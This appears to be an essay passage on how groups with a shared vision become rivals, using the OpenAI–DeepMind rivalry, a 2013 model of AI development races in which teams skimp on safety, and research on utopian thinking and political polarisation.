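People who share a vision may still compete over who carries it out. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google already owned DeepMind, whose founders had much the same ideas about what AGI could do. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. The two groups shared a goal but became rivals because each wanted to be in charge when it was reached.

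Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in 2013. In their model, teams can go faster by taking less care over safety, and the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. Drexler's argument might help, since a team that expects a fair share whoever wins has less reason to neglect safety. A vivid picture of the prize without a promise to share it would increase the danger.

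Popper worried that supporters of rival ideals might have to settle their disagreement by force. Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) analysed seven datasets from the United States and Australia and found that, among Americans, utopian thinking is somewhat more common on the left and the right than in the centre. The people most likely to be motivated by a vision of society may therefore be the least likely to agree on which one to pursue.
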